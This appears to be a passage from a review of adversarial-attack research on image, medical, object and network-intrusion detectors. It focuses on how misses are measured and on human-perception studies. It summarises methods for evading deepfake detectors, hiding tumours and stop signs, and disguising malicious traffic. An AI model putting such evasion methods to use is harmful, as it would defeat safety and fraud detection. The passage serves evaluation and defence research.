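Many papers summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive input scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example, the attack lowers the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86. At the hospital's threshold, the detector now misses seven tumours in ten, but someone who saw only the AUROC would conclude that it still works fairly well.

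The curve under attack is informative only if the attacker lowers each score as far as the budget allows. If the attack stops just below the original threshold, the curve makes the detector look much better than it is.

False-alarm rates vary widely even without an attack. *REALIS* (2026), a collection of real and generated images, compares detectors at a fixed threshold. On average they flag 16 percent of real images, but LASTED flags fewer than 0.05 percent and EFFORT between 52 and 59 percent. A detector that flags so many real images can easily reach high recall, and EFFORT still ranks second on F1, a score that combines recall with precision and does not count real images that the detector correctly passes.

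### Detectors of AI-generated images

A deepfake-image detector misses a fake when it classifies a generated image as a genuine photograph. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that Wang and colleagues had trained on 720,000 images, half of them fakes from a single generator. Its AUROC was 0.97 on unaltered images. Carlini and Farid set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5 percent, which they considered high because fakes are rare among the images people encounter. They altered fakes of 224 × 224 pixels with full access to the detector. An L2 change of 0.02 reduced recall to 50 percent, and a change of 0.1 reduced it to 0.1 percent.

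The paper describes the 50 percent as chance performance, but a detector that guesses at random and flags 5 percent of genuine photographs would also flag only 5 percent of fakes. The detector was therefore still well above chance at an L2 size of 0.02 and far below it at 0.1.

An L2 change of 0.02 averages about a hundredth of a brightness step across the image's 150,528 values, so saving the image to an ordinary file erases it, as Carlini and Farid note. They designed a second attack that changes values by exactly one brightness step in as few pixels as possible. Changing 1 percent of the pixels hid half of the fakes from the detector, changing 4 percent hid 89.7 percent, and changing fewer than 11 percent hid nearly all. To make the detector flag half of the genuine photographs, they had to change almost 7 percent of the pixels, so misses were easier to cause than false alarms. Another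 detector, by Frank and colleagues, found 99 percent of the fakes from one generator, but none of them after one-step changes to half of the pixels.

For their ROC curves, they used an attack that lowers the score as much as possible within a fixed limit on changes to the image. When the attack could change every pixel by one step, the first detector's AUROC fell to 0.0005, meaning that almost every altered fake scored lower than almost every genuine photograph. A defender could catch these fakes by reversing the detector's answers, but would then miss unaltered fakes.

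More recent detectors do no better, although several of them caught few fakes even before the attack. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, tested six detectors on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 genuine photographs, using PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked both classes and, unusually, published separate counts for each.

| Detector | Fakes found before attack | Fakes found under attack | Genuine photographs passed before attack | Genuine photographs passed under attack |
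|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFD | 1 | 0 | 974 | 0 |
| FatFormer | 1 | 0 | 987 | 0 |
| C2PClip | 51 | 0 | 949 | 2 |
| FreqNet | 53 | 0 | 995 | 0 |
| NPR | 86 | 0 | 653 | 0 |
| D3 | 736 | 24 | 942 | 11 |

Only D3, which compares each image with a distorted copy of itself, worked before the attack. Its recall fell from 73.6 to 2.4 percent at a threshold that flagged 5.8 percent of genuine photographs. The other five detectors had accuracies between 37 and 52 percent on unaltered images, close to chance or below it, because they classified nearly every fake as genuine. The attack's success rate on fakes was 100 percent against UFD, but UFD had detected only one fake before the attack. UFD's accuracy fell from 48.75 percent to zero almost entirely because it began to flag genuine photographs as fake.

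Attacking both classes also overstates how much an attacker who only wants misses could lower accuracy. D3's accuracy was 1.75 percent when both classes were attacked. If the genuine photographs had been left unaltered, it would have been 48.3 percent, with the same number of missed fakes.

The same problem affects a larger follow-up, *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026), which tested twenty detectors on images from ten generators released between 2022 and 2026. The best accuracy available when each generator appeared fell from 99.5 to 76 percent over that period, and most of the other detectors were close to 50 percent on the newest generators. With perturbations of 8/255, all twenty fell below 2 percent. This is strong evidence that an attacker can reverse these detectors' answers, but it is little evidence of lost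 detections for those that were already near 50 percent.

An attack can also cause many misses while the usual summary scores stay high. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) restricted the perturbation to a horizontal band where meme captions often appear, covering 22 percent of the image's height. They used an L∞ budget of 16/255 and optimised the perturbation to survive simulated resizing and compression. The detector was a small classifier on top of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text.

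| Measure | Before attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.938 |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 82.0% |
| Recall | 99.0% | 64.4% |

The attacked detector missed more than a third of the fakes (95 percent confidence interval, 29 to 42 percent), although its AUROC of 0.938 would be respectable for an unattacked detector. Its accuracy was 82 percent on a balanced test set, which implies a false-alarm rate below 1 percent, so most of its errors were misses. Budhkar and colleagues did not test whether people notice the band.

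Several other studies report large drops in detector performance without counting missed detections separately. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) attacked four detectors at 8/255 without access to their internals. The strongest attack reduced the average AUROC from 87.5 percent to about zero, and replacing the detectors' feature extractors with versions trained for robustness raised it to 75.7 percent. The attack targeted both fakes and genuine photographs, so the drop in AUROC reflects false alarms as well as misses. But they also measured recall at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and they rejected the attack success rate as a metric because it can't distinguish a powerful attack from a weak detector.

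In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) altered only the fakes, which is the right design for counting misses. The three detectors they tested rebuild each image with a known generator's autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. An autoencoder restores its own generator's images more accurately than genuine photographs, so a small reconstruction error indicates a fake. The attack increases this error. With perturbations of 3/255 or 4/255, the AUROC was generally 0.5 or lower. Demchenko and colleagues report only the AUROC, not recall, because these detectors have no natural threshold and their scores shift from one dataset to another.

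*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reports the attack success rate, defined as the share of attacked images that the detector misclassifies. With a budget of 9/255 and full knowledge of the detector, PGD reached 99.6 percent. With a different model and dataset, it still reached 66.7 percent. These figures include false positives as well as false negatives. They also include images that the detectors would have misclassified anyway, which matters for the second dataset because the detectors' AUROC on it was only 79.8 percent before any attack. The comparison of defences is more informative. Training on PGD images made with several substitute models reduced the average success rate from 85.7 to 16.1 percent when the attacker knew the model and the dataset was familiar, but only from 55.8 to 54.1 percent when both were different.

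In a test that contains only fakes, every successful evasion is a missed detection. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) altered 1,002 generated faces by at most 2/255 and submitted them to a public contest. The organisers' detectors missed 90 percent of them and the other participants' detectors missed 57.6 percent, though both figures include any faces the detectors would have missed anyway. In the contest's detection task, their own entry correctly identified 99.4 percent of standard deepfakes, but this came with a high rate of false alarms on genuine images.

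The label "recall" can be misleading. *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) treats genuine photographs as the positive class, so its recall is the share of photographs that the classifier recognises as genuine, and missed fakes count as "false positives". The difference is trivial without an attack, because the classifier misses 19 of 8,000 fakes and wrongly flags 14 of 8,000 photographs. Under an attack on only the fakes, this recall would stay at 99.8 percent even if every fake passed as genuine.

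One remedy is to set the threshold using attacked images. Hashmi and colleagues (2026) do this with a method that labels an image authentic only if no known generator can reproduce it closely, and otherwise gives no verdict. On unaltered images from the generator SD3-Medium, at most 1 percent of fakes were labeled authentic at a threshold of 0.0365. When the same kind of images were attacked at 8/255, keeping that limit required a threshold of 0.038. The limit is measured rather than proven, and it holds only for the type of attack used to set the threshold.

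The drawback is that the method leaves most images unclassified. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of 3,000 images from Reddit, but generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79. The share that the method could label authentic therefore fell from 37 percent to less than 3 percent. Ordinary detectors do even worse at such a low miss rate. When Hashmi and colleagues set their thresholds so that only 1 percent of fakes passed, most of the twenty detectors, including one with an accuracy of 93 percent, labeled almost no genuine images as authentic.

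### Cancer images and CT scans

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*, Li and Liu (2023) trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to separate malignant from benign breast tumours in microscope images. They then applied the one-step gradient-sign method to the malignant images only. Because all of these images show cancer, the accuracy they report is recall, which fell from 98.90 to 10.99 percent. These percentages fit a test set of 91 cancer images, of which the model recognised 90 before the attack and 10 after it.

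As a defence, they trained a second model on images with random noise. It recognised 96.70 percent of the cancers without an attack and 27.47 percent under it, which would be 88 and 25 images out of 91. This training helped, but the model still missed most cancers under attack, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had found for noise training on digits. The figure under attack is probably too favourable, because a one-step attack is weak and PGD might have hidden more cancers.

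*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) used the stronger attack on three cancer classifiers built on VGG16, another convolutional network. The L∞ budget was 0.004, about one brightness step on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Type of image | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 75.4% | 25.6% |
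| Mammogram | 76.4% | 23.9% |
| Brain MRI | 92.4% | 7.65% |

These figures don't show how many cancers the models missed, because they don't include separate counts for the two classes. For each type of image, however, the accuracies before and under attack add up to almost exactly 100 percent, which is what would happen if the attack reversed nearly every answer, including the wrong ones. An image that the model originally got wrong would then count as correct under attack, whereas robust accuracy in the usual sense counts it as an error regardless of the attack. If so, true robust accuracy was close to zero for all three models, and they missed nearly every cancer they had previously found.

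Joel and colleagues also trained separate networks to detect altered scans before they reach the cancer classifier. The best distinguished altered from unaltered images with 100 percent accuracy for CT and mammograms and 90 percent for MRI. But the attack targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the second network could try to fool both, as the adaptive attacks on earlier defences did.

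In CT, researchers have also attacked a model that judges image quality instead of diagnosing patients. Hospitals want the lowest radiation dose at which faint objects remain visible, and a model can replace human observers in judging thousands of test scans. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) studied such a model in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, using scans of a plastic block containing cylinders 3 to 7 millimetres wide. The model predicts a rating from 0 (no object) to 3 (object certainly present) and marks the object's position.

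The gradient-sign method changed up to 75 percent of the ratings, and a slower search for the smallest L2 perturbation changed about half. Adversarial training reduced the slower attack's success rate to 7 percent without harming ordinary performance. However, the attacks were untargeted, and any change in rating counted as a success. A drop from 3 to 2 leaves the object detected, a rise from 0 to 1 is a false alarm, and only a drop to 0 is a clear miss. The gradient-sign method therefore turned at most 75 percent of the ratings into misses.

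### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a confidence, so it can miss an object in several ways. Testers measure how well a predicted box fits the true one by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A shift of 40 pixels lowers it to 0.43.

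An object counts as found if some box has the right class, a confidence above the threshold and a sufficient IoU with the true box, often at least 0.5. Otherwise it counts as missed. An attacker can cause a miss by lowering the confidence, changing the class or moving the box. If a shift of 40 pixels takes the IoU below the threshold, the box counts as two errors, a miss and a false alarm, although a driver might still find it useful.

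Papers usually summarise these results as average precision. To compute it, testers rank all boxes by confidence, lower the confidence threshold step by step, and average the precision over the levels of recall reached. The common version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Average precision falls when the detector misses objects, but also when it reports objects that aren't there or places boxes inaccurately.

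*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks with random disturbances of equal size, measured as the root-mean-square change per value in brightness steps. One attack makes objects vanish by using ten PGD steps to minimise the error that the detector would have if the correct answer were an empty image, which pushes every detection towards "background". Other attacks make the detector report objects that aren't there, mislabel objects or maximise the total error.

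On a standard photo dataset, the detector Faster R-CNN had an average precision of about 40 percent on unaltered images. Every attack of size 4 reduced it almost to zero. Random noise of size 2 or less did not measurably lower average precision, whether it changed all values slightly or turned scattered pixels black or white, but larger noise did. On a dataset of street scenes, noise had no harmful effect up to size 4 and only a slight one beyond that.

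The attack that invents objects and the attack that removes them both brought average precision close to zero, so these scores can't show how many objects the detector missed. Adding recall at a fixed confidence and IoU would give more information about false negatives.

Görnhardt and colleagues also attacked networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene, and one result closely resembles the tumour example. The attack was meant to erase all cars by relabelling their pixels as whatever lies nearby. The network's overall score, which averages the overlap between predicted and true regions over 19 classes, never fell below 70 percent of its normal value, while ordinary PGD reduced it to 2.7 percent. If the classes scored about equally, erasing every car and nothing else would lower the overall score by only about 5 percent, so an attack on the class that matters most to a driver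 may look mild.

Vanishing attacks are also hard to notice from the detector's output. The researchers built a monitor that flags altered images from inconsistencies in the detector's predictions. Its AUROC for the vanishing attack was 70.6 percent, but at a 5 percent false-alarm rate it caught only 1.7 percent of the altered images, fewer than the 5 percent that random flagging would catch. They explain that the attack raises the detector's confidence that only background is present, so a monitor that relies on detected objects has little to check.

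An attacker without access to the detector's internals can also make objects vanish, though less reliably. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) looked for the smallest set of pixels that still led a detector to report the same object when the rest of the picture was masked. In 62 percent of cases, the set lay at least partly outside the object's box, so the detector was relying on the surroundings. They then disturbed those pixels once, by blurring them, adding noise, shifting them or changing their brightness, without any further search. The next table gives the share of attempts after which the detector reported nothing.

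| Detector | Pixels disturbed inside the box | Pixels disturbed outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| RT-DETR | 0.10% | 0.07% |

The low rates fit the comparison between attacks and noise, because a single disturbance made without a search is close to a random one. In one example, changes entirely outside a cake's box made the detector miss the cake, but its confidence in the cake had been only 0.273. Knowing which pixels matter helps most when combined with a proper search. When Navaratnarajah and colleagues confined Square Attack to these pixels, it changed 7 percent of the image's values instead of 99 percent and succeeded about as often. All these experiments alter the image file directly, unlike attacks with printed patches or modified road signs, which have to work through a camera.

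### Network traffic that must still work

Intrusion detectors look for attacks in network traffic, usually by computing features of each connection such as its duration, packet count and average packet size. A norm on these features means little because one may be in seconds and another in bytes. More importantly, the attacker can't set the features directly. Padding a packet to change the average size also changes the total number of bytes and perhaps the timing. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) calls such unintended changes side-effect features in its survey of earlier work.

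The survey takes the term from Pierazzi and colleagues, who replace the norm with four constraints. The attacker may use only changes that are technically available, the altered object must still do what the original did, the changes must survive any preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. Many perturbations that fool a detector in tests on features alone violate at least one of these constraints, so success rates from those tests overstate what an attacker could achieve. If 80 percent of altered connections pass the detector but only half of those still carry a working attack, the detector has missed working attacks in 40 percent of the altered connections.

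A method by Tan and colleagues, described in the same survey, works within such limits. The attacker can change only outgoing packets, and only as they are sent, before the connection's features are final. The method therefore predicts the final features and uses a learned policy to choose from a fixed set of permitted changes. It evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2 percent of the time. Because the inputs are all attacks, this is a miss rate, but it corresponds to a loss of recall only if the classifiers caught nearly all the attacks before the packets were changed.

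Many tests still change the features directly because that is much easier. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* moves the features of malicious connections towards the average of harmless ones and keeps them within a plausible range, but acknowledges that no real traffic may correspond to the result. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025), on the networks inside cars, tests whether altered messages evade the detector, and also checks whether they would still affect the vehicle as intended by comparing the altered signals with the original attack. A further experiment tests whether an attacker could inject the messages under the network's strict timing, which requires computing the altered sequence in advance.

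## Tests with human observers

Testers can ask people what an altered photograph or scan shows, to check whether the object is still visible. This is equivalent to replaying altered network traffic to see whether the attack still works. If the change has removed the tumour from a scan, "absent" is the correct answer, not a false negative.

### Two claims behind a norm budget

Researchers use a norm budget on the assumption that people will not notice the change and would still give the same answer about what the image shows. Pixel values alone cannot confirm either assumption. To test the first, experimenters ask people to tell altered images from originals. To test the second, they show people only the altered image and ask what is in it.

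Whether an error counts as a miss depends on whether people can still see the object in the perturbed image. If a scan is covered in visible speckle but still shows its tumour, a detector that outputs "absent" has missed it. Whether people notice the perturbation also matters, because someone who sees the speckle may suspect an attack. In 2018 Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, described the idea that adversarial examples must be imperceptible as a common misunderstanding.

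### How well norms predict what people notice

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) state in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* that the L0, L2 and L∞ norms do not correlate with human judgement. They collected people's ratings of how closely adversarial images resemble their originals, and used the ratings to assess fifteen other measures as possible replacements.

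*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that people can see. The measures tested included pixel norms, the Wasserstein distance, structural similarity and norms computed inside a neural network, and none matched people's judgements. The norm with p = 3, which is not among the usual four, came closest, but even its results varied considerably.

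*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a more encouraging result for the learned distance LPIPS. Across seven kinds of attack, each tested at three strengths, LPIPS correlated well with how easily people spotted the changes. The two findings are compatible, since a distance can rank attacks by visibility and still predict poorly what a person will notice in a particular image.

### Changing what people see within a budget

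In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested the second claim with 399 participants. They divided the participants into groups and asked each to label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw images altered to fool a neural network. A third saw images with changes of about the same size, designed to fool people as well as the network. The table gives the share of correct labels.

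| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L0 about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits. A member of the team edited them by hand, changing 4.5 percent of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784. The attack aimed only at the network changed slightly more pixels but did not affect people's accuracy. People who misread the hand-edited digits were confident in their answers, at 4.19 on a five-point scale.

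The results for photographs are weaker evidence against today's tests because the perturbations were larger than those tests usually allow. An L2 size of 6 is twelve times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and an L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits.

They also found that structural similarity can fail in the same way as norms. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. A limit on structural similarity could therefore allow a change of animal while ruling out harmless noise.

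### Changes to the true answer that a model ignores

If a permitted change can alter the true answer, a model that never changes its output within the budget is sometimes wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such cases among handwritten digits. For each digit, their program searched for the most similar example of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then moved the original towards that example as far as the budget allowed. The program did not use the model under test.

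Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit. Under L0, attacks succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing 26 pixels on average. Under L∞, they succeeded on 21 percent of images at a budget of 0.3, the usual one for digits, and on 37 percent at 0.4. Editing by hand raised the success rate at 0.4 to 88 percent.

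One test used a model that had been proven to keep its correct output on 87 percent of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had altered at that budget, the model gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people on only 63 percent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12 percent. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the output stays the same, and for many of these images the right answer had changed.

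Training for robustness made networks more likely to miss a change of digit that people could see. Among the images that people read as a new digit after changes within a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new digit for 33 percent, while a network trained against L∞ changes of 0.3 gave it for none. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but networks trained at a range of budgets followed the same pattern. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

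Ordinary robustness tests can count a detector's miss as a success. Suppose someone alters a healthy scan within the perturbation budget until radiologists see a tumour in it. A very robust detector still outputs "absent". A test that keeps the original label "healthy" counts this output as correct, even though the detector missed a tumour that radiologists can see.

A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. A classifier could then label any image correctly by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

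The researchers chose digits because no other image task had models that were robust to such large changes. In their example with photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a perturbation with an L2 size of 19, more than six times the usual limit for ImageNet.

### Invalid images in a standard benchmark

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that perturbations within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can also erase the true answer. To learn why robust accuracy on such a simple dataset had stalled at about 70 percent, they first measured how much larger networks and more training data would help.

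They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial images from several image generators. They then fitted a formula for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For artificial images as good as real ones, it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. With 316 million weights and 100 million images, the loss is 0.68. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but the 0.48 remains. A second fitted formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, converts 0.68 to about 75 percent and 0.48 to about 90 percent. The predicted ceiling on accuracy under attack is therefore about 90 percent, even with unlimited computation. Approaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best model needed.

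That model reached a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a commercial model that accepts images, labelled the altered versions of those 2,629 images. The three people were right about 64 percent of the time on average. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

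Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or more than a quarter of the model's errors. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the model, for example seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. The rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent.

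The study is good evidence that some of the errors in this benchmark are not real errors, but the exact number is uncertain. There were only three labellers, all from the team that built the model, so they had a stake in the result, and GPT-4 is not a human observer. People also made mistakes on the original photographs. Their accuracy was about 25 percent lower on the altered versions, which implies that they misread between 11 and 15 percent of the originals. Three or four of the ten points of human error would therefore remain without any perturbation.

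Another problem is that the labellers saw only images the model got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. The digit experiments show that a robust model can also keep the original label after the true answer has changed, and such images remain among the 7,371 supposed successes. A detector's recall can be distorted in the same way. Suppose it flags 60 of 100 altered tumour scans, and radiologists see no tumour in 10 of the 40 it missed. Removing those 10 raises recall from 60 to 67 percent. But if the radiologists also see no tumour in 15 of the 60 flagged scans, those must be removed too, and the correct recall is 45 out of 75, or 60 percent.

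The 727 images also depend on the model under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations made against robust networks fooled people more easily than those made against ordinary networks. The share of invalid images may therefore rise as models become more robust, and researchers can't simply reuse one model's list of invalid images for another.

### Small perturbations that shift people's judgements

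Human labels are a weaker check if perturbations can mislead people too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people, who saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing black-and-white patterns that cut off visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were visible, with an L∞ size of 32/255, and were designed to fool ten networks at once. Each network had an added layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does.

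People made more errors on these images than on unaltered ones, but any visible disturbance might have that effect. The researchers therefore also tested images in which each perturbation was turned upside down before being added to its photograph. Flipping a perturbation keeps every norm the same but destroys its match with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of images. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original perturbations than with the flipped ones (95 percent confidence interval).

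In another test, neither of the two answers was correct. For example, people might see an image of an airplane, altered at 40/255 so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance, which blurring or loss of detail alone would not explain.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the limit on viewing time and used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and had to say which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed an omelette. Someone unaffected by the perturbations would pick the version altered towards the named category half of the time. On average,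 people picked it 3 to 5 percentage points more often than that in one experiment and 5 to 7 points more often in the other two.

The effect was detectable even at 2/255. When two versions of an image were altered towards different classes, people's choices agreed with the perturbation 52 percent of the time at this size, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. Participants made few errors when naming what was in a single altered image, even at 16/255. The original label was therefore still correct for most of these images, and a detector that failed to find the object would have produced a false negative.

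This result and the 727 invalid images at 8/255 came from very different materials, so they don't necessarily conflict. The CIFAR-10 perturbations came from a highly robust network. Veerabadran and colleagues used ordinary networks and photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, in which objects are much easier to recognise than in the tiny CIFAR-10 images. A perturbation budget may therefore be safe for one collection and model but not for another.

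Researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the labels that machines gave to many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of that agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance. The comparisons within pairs are less open to this objection, because both versions come from the same photograph and people's preference between them changes with the question.

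Elsayed and colleagues treated the judgement of people with unlimited time as the true answer. They add that anyone who tries to fool people without a time limit will need a better standard than human labels. In medicine, a biopsy can sometimes provide one by establishing whether a patient has cancer, regardless of how the scan looks.

### Mammograms with the cancer edited out

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used mammograms from 1,284 women, including 366 with biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained a detector, which found cancer in 44 of the 74 test images that contained it. They then altered the images with a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that learns to recognise its fakes. After the changes, the detector classified 42 of those 44 images as negative.

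The generator removed the cancerous tissue from the images instead of adding faint noise within a norm budget, and detections fell from 44 to 2. If no cancer remained visible, "negative" was a correct reading of the image, although it was wrong about the patient. The result shows that someone who can rewrite a hospital's images can hide a cancer from the detector, but not that the detector would miss a cancer that is still in the image. It should not be counted with results on small perturbations. Protecting the image files from tampering would help against this attack, but making the detector more robust to noise would not.

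Five breast radiologists looked at 436 images, about half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Each radiologist identified between 29 and 71 percent of the altered images, which had cancer either added or removed. For the 38 images with cancer removed, the range was 24 to 68 percent. Some radiologists also rejected many genuine images. One identified 51 percent of the altered images but accepted only 65 percent of the genuine ones.

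The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and took a second test with new images. One radiologist's detection rate for removed cancers rose from 68 to 84 percent, while the least experienced radiologist's fell from 50 to 22 percent. Showing people examples is therefore an unreliable defence.

Zhou and colleagues argue that experts would catch faint noise more easily than these edits, because noise would leave the tumour visible, contradicting the detector's answer. This protection exists only if a radiologist still reads the scan. The study did not test whether the edited images would mislead a radiologist's diagnosis, because the five readers judged only whether each image was real, not whether it showed cancer.

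## Physical tests and deployed systems

An attacker who cannot edit the image file has to alter the object itself, or the light that falls on it, and leave the camera to take the picture. For a printed patch, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, write the image that reaches the detector as

M · A(P) + (1 − M) · x

Here x is the ordinary image, P is the printed pattern, and A is the combined effect of distance, angle and light on the pattern before it reaches the sensor. M is 1 where the patch appears and 0 elsewhere. The attacker chooses P but cannot control A, so attackers usually look for a pattern that lowers the detector's average score over many simulated viewing conditions, though it can still fail in some of them. Tests described as physical often don't use a camera. Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ColorFD* that researchers still evaluate most physical attacks digitally.

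### Size without a norm

A patch can change the pixel values it covers by their full range, so the usual norm budgets do not describe it. Suppose a patch covers 5 percent of a 640 × 640 colour image and changes every value there by 0.5. The L2 norm of that change is 124, while the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0, scaled to that image size, is 8.6. Researchers instead describe a physical attack by the area it covers, whether people notice it, or what the equipment costs. A detector with high robust accuracy at 8/255 may still fail against a patch.

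Most patches are easy to see, but a driver can still recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, so a detector that misses the sign has produced a false negative.

### Stop signs and moving cameras

Eykholt and colleagues introduced RP2, one of the best-known sticker attacks, in 2017. Wang, Xie and colleagues rebuilt it for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) and found that it hid signs from a detector 60.5 percent of the time. They report a rate of 63.5 percent for the original tests.

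Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, found that the printed patterns of the time did not disrupt detection from a moving camera. They attributed this to scale, and expected a car to misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. An object's width in pixels is its real width times the camera's focal length (in pixels), divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide covers 75 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. At 30 metres, each pixel averages an area of the sign 3 centimetres across, so finer detail in the pattern is lost. Lu and colleagues thought adversarial examples might have little practical impact unless someone found patterns that worked from most viewpoints.

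In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made patterns that fooled two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO. The patterns kept working across video sequences when added digitally, and some also worked as physical objects, but the changes had to be large.

Later measurements support part of the objection. Wang and colleagues printed RP2 and two newer attacks, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), and measured outdoors how often each hid a stop sign from a detector whose internals the attacker knew.

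| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |

Every attack has a range where it is weak, but SIB hides the sign more often than not at all distances, which is much more than Lu and colleagues expected. There is no general rule about which distances favour the attacker. Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a stop sign carrying another printed patch, SysAdv, and found nearly the reverse of the RP2 pattern. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It succeeded in 78 percent of frames between 12 and 8 metres, 100 percent between 8 and 4 metres, and 46 percent closer than 4 metres. Their success rate includes wrong labels and badly placed boxes as well as misses.

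### People and distant vehicles

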